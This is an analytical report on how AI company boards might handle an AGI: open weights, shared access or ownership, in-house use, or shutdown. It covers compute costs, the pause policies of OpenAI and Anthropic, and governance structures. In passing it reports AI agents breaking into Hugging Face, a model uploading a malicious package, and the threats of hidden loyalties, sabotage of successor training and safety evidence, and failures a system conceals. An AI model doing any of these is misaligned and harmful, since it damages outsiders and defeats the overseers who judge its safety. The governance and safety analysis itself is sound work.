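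Publishing the weights would be most effective at preventing insiders from keeping an ability to themselves, since outsiders would have the same system. It would help less against hidden loyalties in the system. Researchers could search the published weights for them, but detection methods are immature, and a ministry might be running an altered version. Publication would do almost nothing to stop a leader from filling the army with obedient machines. It could even help a plotter without an AI company, who could download the weights and train the system to obey only the plotter.

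To counter concentration of power, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders, though they don't recommend publishing them. They also want developers to audit these systems for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse by their own staff, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer's secret loyalties affect every system.

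### How many copies a household, a firm and a state could run

If everyone had the weights, power would depend on who could run them and on what scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, gives an idea of the differences. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports the cloud company's test on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which handled 64 requests at once and generated 2,073 tokens a second in total, or about 32 per request. Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the server in November 2026. If each request counts as one working copy of the model, that is about 84 cents an hour per copy.

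A household could run K3 on its own laptop or rent a share of a server. Latent Space describes an enthusiast who got K3 working on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, at 16 seconds per token. At that speed, the laptop would produce about 5,400 tokens a day, which one copy on the server would produce in under three minutes. For $200 a month, the household could rent enough of the server, at cost, to run one copy for almost eight hours a day.

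A firm with $1 million a year for computing could rent two such servers and run 128 copies around the clock.

A reasonable yardstick for a state is the largest AI data centre known in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that it had the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. If a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, the data centre is equivalent to 35,000 eight-chip B300 servers, enough to run about 2.2 million copies of the system.

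| Who runs the model | With what | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Household | A 64-gigabyte laptop | About 1/500 of one |
| Household | $200 a month | One, for about eight hours a day |
| Firm | $1 million a year | 128 |
| State or giant company | The largest known data centre | About 2.2 million |

The absolute numbers are rough. Lambda, another cloud company, got only 298 tokens a second from 16 slightly older chips, on requests with long inputs. But the ratios depend mainly on how many chips each side has, and the state has more than 17,000 times as many copies as the firm. The state could also pay for faster copies. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports up to 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, more than ten times the speed of a copy on Spheron's server.

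The type of chip matters as much as the number. Spheron cites a setup with 32 H100s that produced only 14 tokens a second across four requests. At Spheron's prices, each token would cost nearly 200 times as much as on the B300 server. That comparison is extreme because the H100 setup was running so few requests, but free weights are clearly worth much less to people who can't get recent chips.

Publishing an AGI would therefore shift power from its developer to the owners of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so other companies and governments could run the system on a large scale, turning a monopoly into an oligopoly. Nvidia would benefit because free models increase the demand for chips, which gives Huang a commercial reason for his position, however sincere he is.

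For some purposes, having access to the system matters more than running many copies of it. A newspaper could examine a government's accounts with a hundred copies, and a town could find the flaws in its own network. But a surveillance programme, an arms industry or an AI laboratory gains from every extra copy. Open weights would therefore help citizens scrutinise a powerful institution and defend themselves against it, but would not give them equal power.

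Their independence would also be limited. The household with $200 a month runs its copy on someone else's server, which a government can order the owner to switch off. Only people with their own hardware could ignore the order, and to run a model of K3's size they would need a machine that costs several hundred thousand dollars, or would have to accept very slow output from a cheaper one. Smaller and cheaper models may eventually reach the same level, but a board can't rely on that during the first months after publication.

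### Four kinds of democratisation

Supporters of open release often say that it democratises AI. *Democratising AI*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of this claim: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, distributing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over how society governs it. These goals can conflict, and the paper warns against assuming that wider access achieves all four.

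Open weights work best for sharing the use of a system, because no single supplier can cut people off. They only partly open up its development. Anyone with the skill and chips can adapt K3, but Moonshot didn't publish the training data, and few people could afford to train a successor.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't directly distribute the profits made from it. Users gain when competing hosts lower their prices, but a host that owns thousands of chips can gain far more than a customer who saves a few dollars. A firm that builds on the model can keep whatever it earns, and the release pays nothing to people who lose their jobs to the model.

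Open weights provide no shared control, since each user can ignore what the others decide. The decision to publish isn't democratic either, because a few executives or directors make it for everyone affected, including people who would have voted against it.

Seger and colleagues give governance the main role because someone has to settle conflicts between the other three goals. Seger is also a more cautious advocate than Huang. In another 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, she and different co-authors concluded that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and looked for other ways to achieve the benefits of openness.

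### Sharing access, ownership or profits instead

The free version of ChatGPT already gives people access to OpenAI's models without the weights. In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's computing power, which he called "universal basic compute". Unlike free weights, a share of computing power would be useful to someone who owns no hardware. But if the United States divided the data centre in the example equally among its 340 million people, each could use one copy of K3.1 Pro for only about nine minutes a day. If it were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get less than half a minute.

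The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If so, free access for everyone would come with strict usage limits, while companies paid for the remaining capacity.

The same capacity would go further if it were shared with institutions, as Davidson and colleagues propose. One per cent of that data centre could run about 22,000 copies. A hundred legislatures, courts, newspapers and universities could have more than 200 each, which is more than the firm in the example rents for $1 million a year. This seems a better check on power than giving them weights they can't afford to run, but the owner could cut them off in a crisis, when they needed the system most. A guarantee of access would be more credible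 if several independent companies in different countries ran the copies.

Public ownership goes further. Berkman Klein Center's *Public AI* (2024) presents a white paper in which SJ Klein and colleagues call for public investment in AI infrastructure so that people outside technology companies can shape its development. A public laboratory that competes with private ones would add another centre of power. But a government that took over the only AGI project would control AGI as well as the army and police, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to plot a coup.

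Bostrom objects to nationalisation for a different reason. Even if it remained fully democratic, an American government project would exclude non-Americans, about 95.8% of the world's people, from ownership and influence.

Bostrom's alternative, Open Global Investment, would leave AGI to one or more companies in which people and governments worldwide could buy shares. In his example, a single foreign country might own up to 20%. The host government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. Foreign states and wealthy individuals would then have a financial reason to protect the arrangement, and perhaps slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom relies on company law and property rights because they already exist, whereas a new international body could take years to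 set up. He concedes that rival powers would probably continue their own projects.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that this is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and at 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns.

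The comparison is less favourable when the worry is concentrated power. The Gini coefficient describes the whole distribution, and nationalisation scores badly because so many people own nothing. But if all Americans had equal stakes, the 1% of the world's people with the largest stakes would hold about 24% of the project. Under Open Global Investment, the richest 1% would probably hold around half, since they own almost half of the world's wealth and shares are more unequally distributed than wealth in general. (Equal stakes and a healthy democracy are generous assumptions about nationalisation, as Bostrom notes.)

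Voting rights could widen the difference. Bostrom imagines some shares with one vote each and others, perhaps for founders, with 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. These numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company could use the same structure without that aim.

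Owning shares also doesn't entitle anyone to use the system. The company would choose its customers, and the host government could restrict sales.

| Method | Wide use | Wide development | Shared profits | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes, within the limits of people's hardware or budget | Adaptation, but rarely training a successor | Only through lower prices and new businesses | No |
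| Free or subsidised service | Yes, on the owner's terms | Only if the owner offers fine-tuning | No, though users benefit | No |
| Public ownership | If the government allows it | If the government allows it | Among that country's citizens | Through that country's politics |
| Open Global Investment | If the company sells widely | If the company allows it | Among shareholders, and more widely through taxes | Among shareholders and the host government |

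A board could combine these by, for example, selling access to everyone, reserving capacity for institutions that scrutinise the powerful, and placing a large block of shares with charities or public funds. Bostrom suggests the last step so that people too poor to buy shares would still have someone voting on their behalf. The board could do all this without publishing the weights, but it would only work if the owner kept its promises, and advocates of openness doubt that any owner would.

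### Dean Ball and the cost of open weights

In July 2026 the argument about power turned to who would pay for AI. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI posted some observations, which onusoz (2026) reproduced with a sarcastic reply about how much cartels accelerate progress. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, by deterring further investment in chips and data centres. He also thought that if they came to dominate, one probable outcome was "full AI communism", a "dystopian hellscape" in which the state would provide AI as a public good.

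Ball wrote that he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk, and he dismissed talk of banning open source as one of the "dumber motifs" of the debate. He predicted that the Trump administration would discourage Chinese models by creating regulatory doubt about them. He also recalled that, while he worked in government, lobbyists had asked it to fund a data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

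His argument about investment rests on a point he made in June, quoted in Willison (2026), that a developer earns most of its money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. The length of that period can therefore determine whether a model recovers its training cost. For example, a hypothetical model might cost $10 billion to train and earn $2 billion a month after running costs until an open model matches it. It would earn $14 billion with a seven-month lead but only $8 billion with a four-month lead.

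In June, Ball directed this argument at the US government, which was delaying releases and limiting access. He wrote that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred companies that officials approved. By his reasoning, restricting a model can deter investment just as publishing one can.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replied that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies also supply public goods, he argued, and open-source software is the standard example. Linux, a free operating system, copies many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, similarly argued that all proprietary software, including the leading AI models, is built on open-source software.

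Linux is a weaker precedent than it looks because thousands of people and companies each contributed a part they needed, whereas someone must spend a very large sum training a leading model before anybody can use it. Stout also argued that Ball's position is inconsistent, since frontier models should attract investment despite free substitutes if they are valuable. But a model can be very valuable to society and still lose money if its developer's lead is too short, as in the example.

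Ben Thompson's reply is harder for Ball to answer because it challenges the assumption that a developer stops making money when others catch up. His Stratechery article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that downloading a model saves the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. If three companies spend $10, $15 and $20 to produce each batch of equally good answers, and customers need all three companies, the price settles at about $20 a batch. The most expensive producer then makes no profit, while the cheapest makes about $10 a batch. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have some of the lowest costs, because they have had longer to make their models efficient.

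K3's prices support part of this. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens when GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, but it reportedly uses significantly more tokens to reach an answer, and would cost the same per answer if it used twice as many.

Lambert agreed with Ball that strong open models would reduce the leading laboratories' profits and slow their investment. Unlike Ball, he considered this a net good, because it would give society more time and leave less power with a few companies. His view fits the concerns about loss of control better than Ball's does. However, an article in Palladium warned that weakening American laboratories could harm the country's military supremacy.

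Investment figures don't yet show whether open models reduce spending on AI. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November, so open models have not stopped the boom. But companies order data centres years ahead, and nobody knows how much they would have built without competition from free models.

Ball's prediction about the state is weaker than his point about profits. If developers couldn't recover the cost of training, chip makers and cloud companies might pay for open models to sell more chips and computing power. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* suggests this when it explains that so many companies signed Nvidia's letter because they want to stop "one layer" of the industry from taking most of the money. An AGI might still cost more than these companies would pay, and then a government could well become the main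 funder. But it could do so without becoming the only supplier, and a single supplier is what should frighten people who worry about concentrated power.

Most of the participants had commercial interests. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Google and Ball's employer, OpenAI, didn't sign Nvidia's letter at first but did so within days, after their absence drew attention. Anthropic didn't sign. It then stated that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

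The dispute was also about models a few months behind the best. A board that published the first AGI would give up its lead immediately, so Ball's point about lost revenue would apply fully. Even Lambert, who defends open models, thinks it is safest for closed models to stay several months ahead, and says that publishing a model that is alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

### Meta's change of position

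Meta shows how much a company's commitment to openness can depend on its business. When it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also wrote that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business.

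A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, and criticised rivals who wanted a central system to do all the valuable work while humanity lived on "a dole of its output". But he added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was by then spending heavily to catch up with the leading laboratories, so it also had a commercial reason for caution.

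Lambert's July 2026 list of the leading developers' best models marks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as open-weight, but not Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. That same month, Meta signed Nvidia's letter praising open weights. Signing the letter is consistent with keeping Muse Spark closed if Meta wants open models to exist but not to open its own best one, though that differs greatly from its 2024 position. Zuckerberg became more careful about openness when it came to superintelligence, even though his argument about concentrated power would apply more strongly there than it did to Llama.

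## Keeping the system in-house or shutting it down

Developers that don't publish a system's weights usually still let people use it in some form. A board could instead restrict an AGI to the company's own staff or shut it down. Both options would deny the public access, but only in-house use would leave the company with all of the system's power.

### Why a developer might keep AGI to itself

Safety testing is the most respectable reason to keep a system in-house, because staff can watch it closely and shut it down without disrupting customers. Secrecy also protects the developer's lead, since rivals can't query the system to train on its answers and may not know what it can do.

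The most tempting reason to keep the system in-house is that it could help build its successor. The company might gain more from using its chips for AI research than for serving the public. If a company progressed at double the ordinary pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and kept its best system secret for six months, it would make a year's worth of ordinary progress that nobody outside had seen.

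However, developers have a financial reason to release their models. If Ball is right that a developer earns most of a model's revenue in the few months before competitors catch up, a company that keeps its model secret during those months may never recover the lost revenue. One participant in a forum discussion, *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, doubts that AI could suddenly race ahead in secret, because that would take an abrupt jump in ability rather than steady acceleration, and many competitors would be attempting the same thing.

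Companies have stronger models than the public can use, though outsiders can't tell how much stronger. METR saw performance data on unreleased models at Anthropic, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which would widen the gap. But Rojas describes only a delay in pre-training a future model, with the current ones still on sale, and that delay isn't evidence that Anthropic has a stronger model in-house.

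A system can harm outsiders without being on general sale, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) mentions another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python code. In-house use may increase some dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that sabotage by an AI system is currently most plausible inside the large AI companies, where the system could interfere with its successors' training and with the evidence staff use to judge its safety. Staff may also use tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

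### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that in-house AGI would be dangerous even if the people controlling it meant well. He defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

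He claims that a developer will be able to keep such a system secret for months, and will want to. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months to announce a leading ability after it first exists. He expects them to wait longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. As AI takes over the research, fewer people will need to know about the system. He thinks the company will tell the White House, because a president who knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

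Events in 2026 partly contradict him. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while withholding it, and later let METR's staff inside the company. A company that sells shares also has a reason to boast about its best systems. But it can boast in general terms and keep the details to itself, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the system was safe, and even fewer to decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that a system tries to hide from ordinary ones, which engineers can fix as they appear. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce several. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The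 benefit may be less than proportional, since a system that can fool a few dozen experts might also fool thousands. But outsiders would try different methods and, as Bostrom argued, are less likely to fool themselves, so this part of Kokotajlo's argument seems sound.

He adds that even if the system works as intended, the people who control it will be tempted to keep their power. For instance, they might fear a trial for reckless decisions they made along the way and ask the system how to avoid one. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Altman describes a similar temptation, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

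The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disclosure would not make the race much worse. Kokotajlo used to believe the opposite, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The comparison works for a state with good spies, but less well for other American companies and developers of open models, which could save months by learning that something is possible.

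Kokotajlo's proposals reduce this problem because they would reveal what a system can do without revealing how to build it. He doesn't want the weights published, since terrorists could use them. A company whose system passed a set benchmark would post the scores of its best internal models, explain publicly why it believed they were safe, and leave its staff free to criticise the explanation. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, whereas Anthropic has admitted six people from METR.

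Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. They must cover any in-house model that does large-scale research without human supervision, so readers would at least learn that such a system existed. But outside researchers can't test a model using only a report. If a board adopted all of Kokotajlo's proposals, its system would no longer be in-house but under a large trusted-access scheme for researchers. That seems the better choice for a board whose real motive is safety testing.

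### What each kind of shutdown stops

"Shutting down" an AGI can mean four different things, and each leaves some dangers in place.

| Step | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Stronger successors | Misuse and accidents with the existing system |
| Withdraw public access | Misuse through the company's service | In-house accidents, abuse by insiders, theft |
| Switch off every copy and store the weights | All use by the company | Theft, or a later decision to restart |
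| Delete the weights | Theft of the file, and a quick restart | Retraining by anyone with the methods, data and chips |

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 belongs in the top row because it postponed a training run while existing models stayed on sale. Earlier that year, the company had to withdraw public access. According to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), the White House shut down its flagship models in June, shortly after Anthropic released a model it had been withholding. Anthropic's models later returned to the market. Withdrawing public access doesn't prevent a company's own staff from using the system, so on its own it turns a public service into an in-house one.

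If a board shuts the system down because it behaved dangerously, researchers need the weights to find out why. If the board deletes them, the next developer may repeat the mistake. The board could instead store the weights offline, where they would still be a target for theft, and divide the means of unlocking them among several organisations so that no single one could restart the system.

### When a lone shutdown reduces risk

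A shutdown by one company helps most if its rivals are far behind or will stop too. If they continue, the shutdown could delay the arrival of AGI by no more than the company's lead, whether that is three years or four months.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a less careful rival will later build one with a 20% chance. If the careful developer shuts its system down, the total risk is 20%. If it carries on and nothing else changes, the risk is 28%, because either system could cause the catastrophe. Carrying on is therefore safer only if the developer's presence lowers the rival's risk below about 11%, for instance by producing safety methods that the rival adopts.

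With five such rivals, the risk is about 67% if the careful developer shuts down and just over 70% if it continues without influencing any of them. To justify continuing, it now only has to reduce each rival's risk from 20% to about 18%. The case for a lone shutdown therefore weakens as the number of rivals grows, unless the shutdown persuades some of them to stop. But the calculation relies on the developer's own estimate of its influence, and every developer wants to see itself as more careful than its rivals.

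If rivals are close and won't stop on their own, a board can offer to shut its system down if they do the same. The idea has some support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. People who say this may be sincere, or may be counting on others to refuse. A conditional offer would help show which is true if it named the rivals and specified how each company could verify the others' compliance.

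Whether a shutdown helps also depends on how well the developer has protected the weights and methods. If someone has already stolen a copy, deleting the original could leave the thief with the only working AGI, and the developer would do better to keep its own running for defenders. In a report on protecting model weights, cited by Anthropic (2026), the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible", and it expects companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

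Methods are harder to secure than weights because staff remember them. If the company shuts the system down, researchers who disagree can take what they know to a rival and shorten the delay the shutdown was meant to create. A board would need to keep these people and give them other work, as Anthropic did on a small scale during its delay.

Finally, the decision has to survive opposition from staff, investors and governments. Staff can threaten to resign together, as nearly all of OpenAI's did in 2023 after its board dismissed Altman. Investors may have even more at stake. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its shares rose eleven days later on news of the six-week delay, so investors don't punish every kind of caution, but a permanent shutdown would destroy most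 of the value of their new shares.

A government may want the system to keep running. Desmarais reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering federal agents to stop using Claude. If officials did this over a chatbot, they might go much further to obtain an AGI.

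A board that expects someone to overrule it has to be careful about storing the weights, because they could pass to new directors who care less about safety. Deleting them would at least force the new directors to train the system again. The board might also bargain while it still has some control over the decision, for example by agreeing to limited use under outside supervision.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

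Instead of shutting down alone, a developer could help a rival that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 Charter because it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", typically once that project is more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

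In principle, this is much better than shutting down alone. There would be one fewer competitor, and the careful leader would gain OpenAI's staff and chips, which would lengthen its lead and make it easier to delay for safety. OpenAI would also keep some influence over the result.

The promise is hard to apply, however. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and had overtaken it. The clause works best when one project is clearly ahead, but in 2026 the leading companies were only weeks apart in some abilities. Several of them, including OpenAI, could meet the two-year trigger at once, and the Charter has no rule for deciding which should stop. No rival can demand help under the clause, because the details depend on future agreements.

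OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. As Desmarais noticed, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the clause out. In them, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when and why its operating principles change, but it doesn't explain this omission. The Charter remained on the company's website afterwards, and OpenAI may still consider the promise binding, but nobody outside the company could safely plan on it.

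### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that didn't depend on a rival's actions. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

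On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that no longer contains an unconditional commitment to pause. Its central reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. Semafor quotes an executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

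Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
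- A single company might find it impossible to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, including the security that RAND described.

These reasons suggest that the old policy had probably become painful, but not all of them justify abandoning the pause. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure about a threshold, and it could have continued to do so. If the company couldn't provide a safeguard, it was supposed to pause under the original policy. The decision therefore depends mainly on the argument about rivals. As the example with five rivals shows, that argument can be right only if Anthropic's presence makes the others noticeably safer.

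Anthropic has some evidence of such influence. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But that influence came partly from the example Anthropic set by being willing to bind itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't, and reports that many close observers consider the change a broken promise.

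Anthropic's new policy still includes conditional promises to delay highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too.

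In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz objects that it sets no requirement a model must meet before deployment, and that Anthropic is firmly committed to safety only when it is in the lead. This condition is harder to meet if every developer keeps its strongest models in-house, because Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Anthropic can also change the policy easily, and it issued three more versions by the end of May.

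The most prominent criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, which it warns could escape human control. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemns a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The statement refers only to weakened "safety pledges", but *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' announcement names the dropped commitment to pause. The organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

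More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it, and a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power without agreeing on whether it should have paused. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, at least about the February change, because the company published the new policy that day with a long explanation of what had gone wrong with the old one.

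Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next model. Nolan links the timing to mounting criticism from the AI safety community, though nobody has shown that the criticism caused the decision. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But without one, Anthropic now chooses when to stop and for how long, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether six weeks was enough.

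### The cost of withholding

Withholding an AGI would lead to more deaths if the system would have found cures. About 60 million people die each year. If the AGI's discoveries would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths, or about one in 160,000 of the people alive. A month's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 160,000. But it is hard to know whether a delay would lower that chance at all, and it may not if one developer shuts down its system while several close rivals continue.

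Keeping the system in-house gives up less of the benefit than shutting it down, because the company can still publish any cures the system finds. But its own staff would choose the problems, and they can't know what every hospital, farm or laboratory would have tried. OpenAI expects much of the benefit, including new science, to come from giving everyone access to capable systems. It also argues that society has to live with each level of ability to learn how to handle it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such systems, but its experience with GPT-2 gives the view some support. The company now calls its worry about publishing GPT-2's weights "misplaced". The world lost very little by waiting nine months for the largest version, but it could lose a lot if a company made the same mistake with an AGI.

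Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows how quickly a competitor can replace a developer that refuses a customer. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February 2026, the same month that Anthropic refused. Anthropic had kept its model out of uses it objected to, but the military still had AI, and Anthropic had lost its say over how the military used it. The refusal didn't ruin the company, though. Some users left ChatGPT for Claude, and by April Anthropic's valuation had reached about $800 billion, similar to OpenAI's.

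A company that shut down its AGI would lose its product as well as a customer, leaving it much less to fall back on. It would still have its researchers and test results, and people would have good reason to believe it. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation over the risk of human extinction drew a surge of public attention. A company that gave up a product as valuable as AGI and published its reasons would draw even more.

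## How far the decision belongs to boards, courts and governments

Someone must have the authority to decide what a company does with its AGI, from publishing the weights to deleting them, and the power to enforce that decision. Company law gives the authority to the board of directors. OpenAI's directors have had unusually wide authority since 2015, yet when they dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, he returned to the job within five days. In June 2026, a letter from the US government was enough to make a model unavailable to all its users.

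### What the boards can do on paper

OpenAI started as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", according to the non-profit lawyer Rose Chan Loui in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). She stresses that this was the organisation's legal purpose, not just an aspiration. But the words "when applicable" left the directors to decide when to open source the technology. OpenAI's current stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, doesn't mention open source.

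By 2019 OpenAI had raised only $130 million in donations, so it set up a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit, whose board could dismiss the chief executive. The company capped investors' profits, warned them that it might never make a profit, and said they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On those terms, the board could have shelved the company's best model without breaking any promise to investors. But the directors were part-time volunteers with few resources of their own. Chan Loui notes that the non-profit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors later valued the company it controlled at more than $150 billion.

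A reorganisation in October 2025 turned the non-profit into the OpenAI Foundation and the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and staff and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation keeps control through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, points out that its right to do so is not exclusive.

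OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state, contains the terms that matter most for a release. In return for these terms, the Attorney General agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even if the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's.

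These powers are better suited to closing a system than to opening one. The committee can stop the Group from publishing an AGI's weights, but nothing in the memorandum lets it order the Group to publish them, even if its members decided that a closed AGI would leave OpenAI with too much power. To get the weights published, the Foundation would have to find directors who agreed, and those directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests unless they could treat concentrated power as a safety issue. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the directors could treat it that way.

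Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. The campaign questions the committee's independence. As of September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

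The break-in at Hugging Face also exposed a practical limit on directors' oversight of in-house use. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it, and the company later took a week to realise that its agents had carried out the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee had heard by then. Directors who meet part-time can halt a release because the company must bring it to them before launch. In-house use has no launch date, so they depend on somebody telling them when something goes wrong.

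Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the company | 26% when the reorganisation closed | None for the trustees |
| Directors it can choose | All of them | A growing number, eventually a majority |
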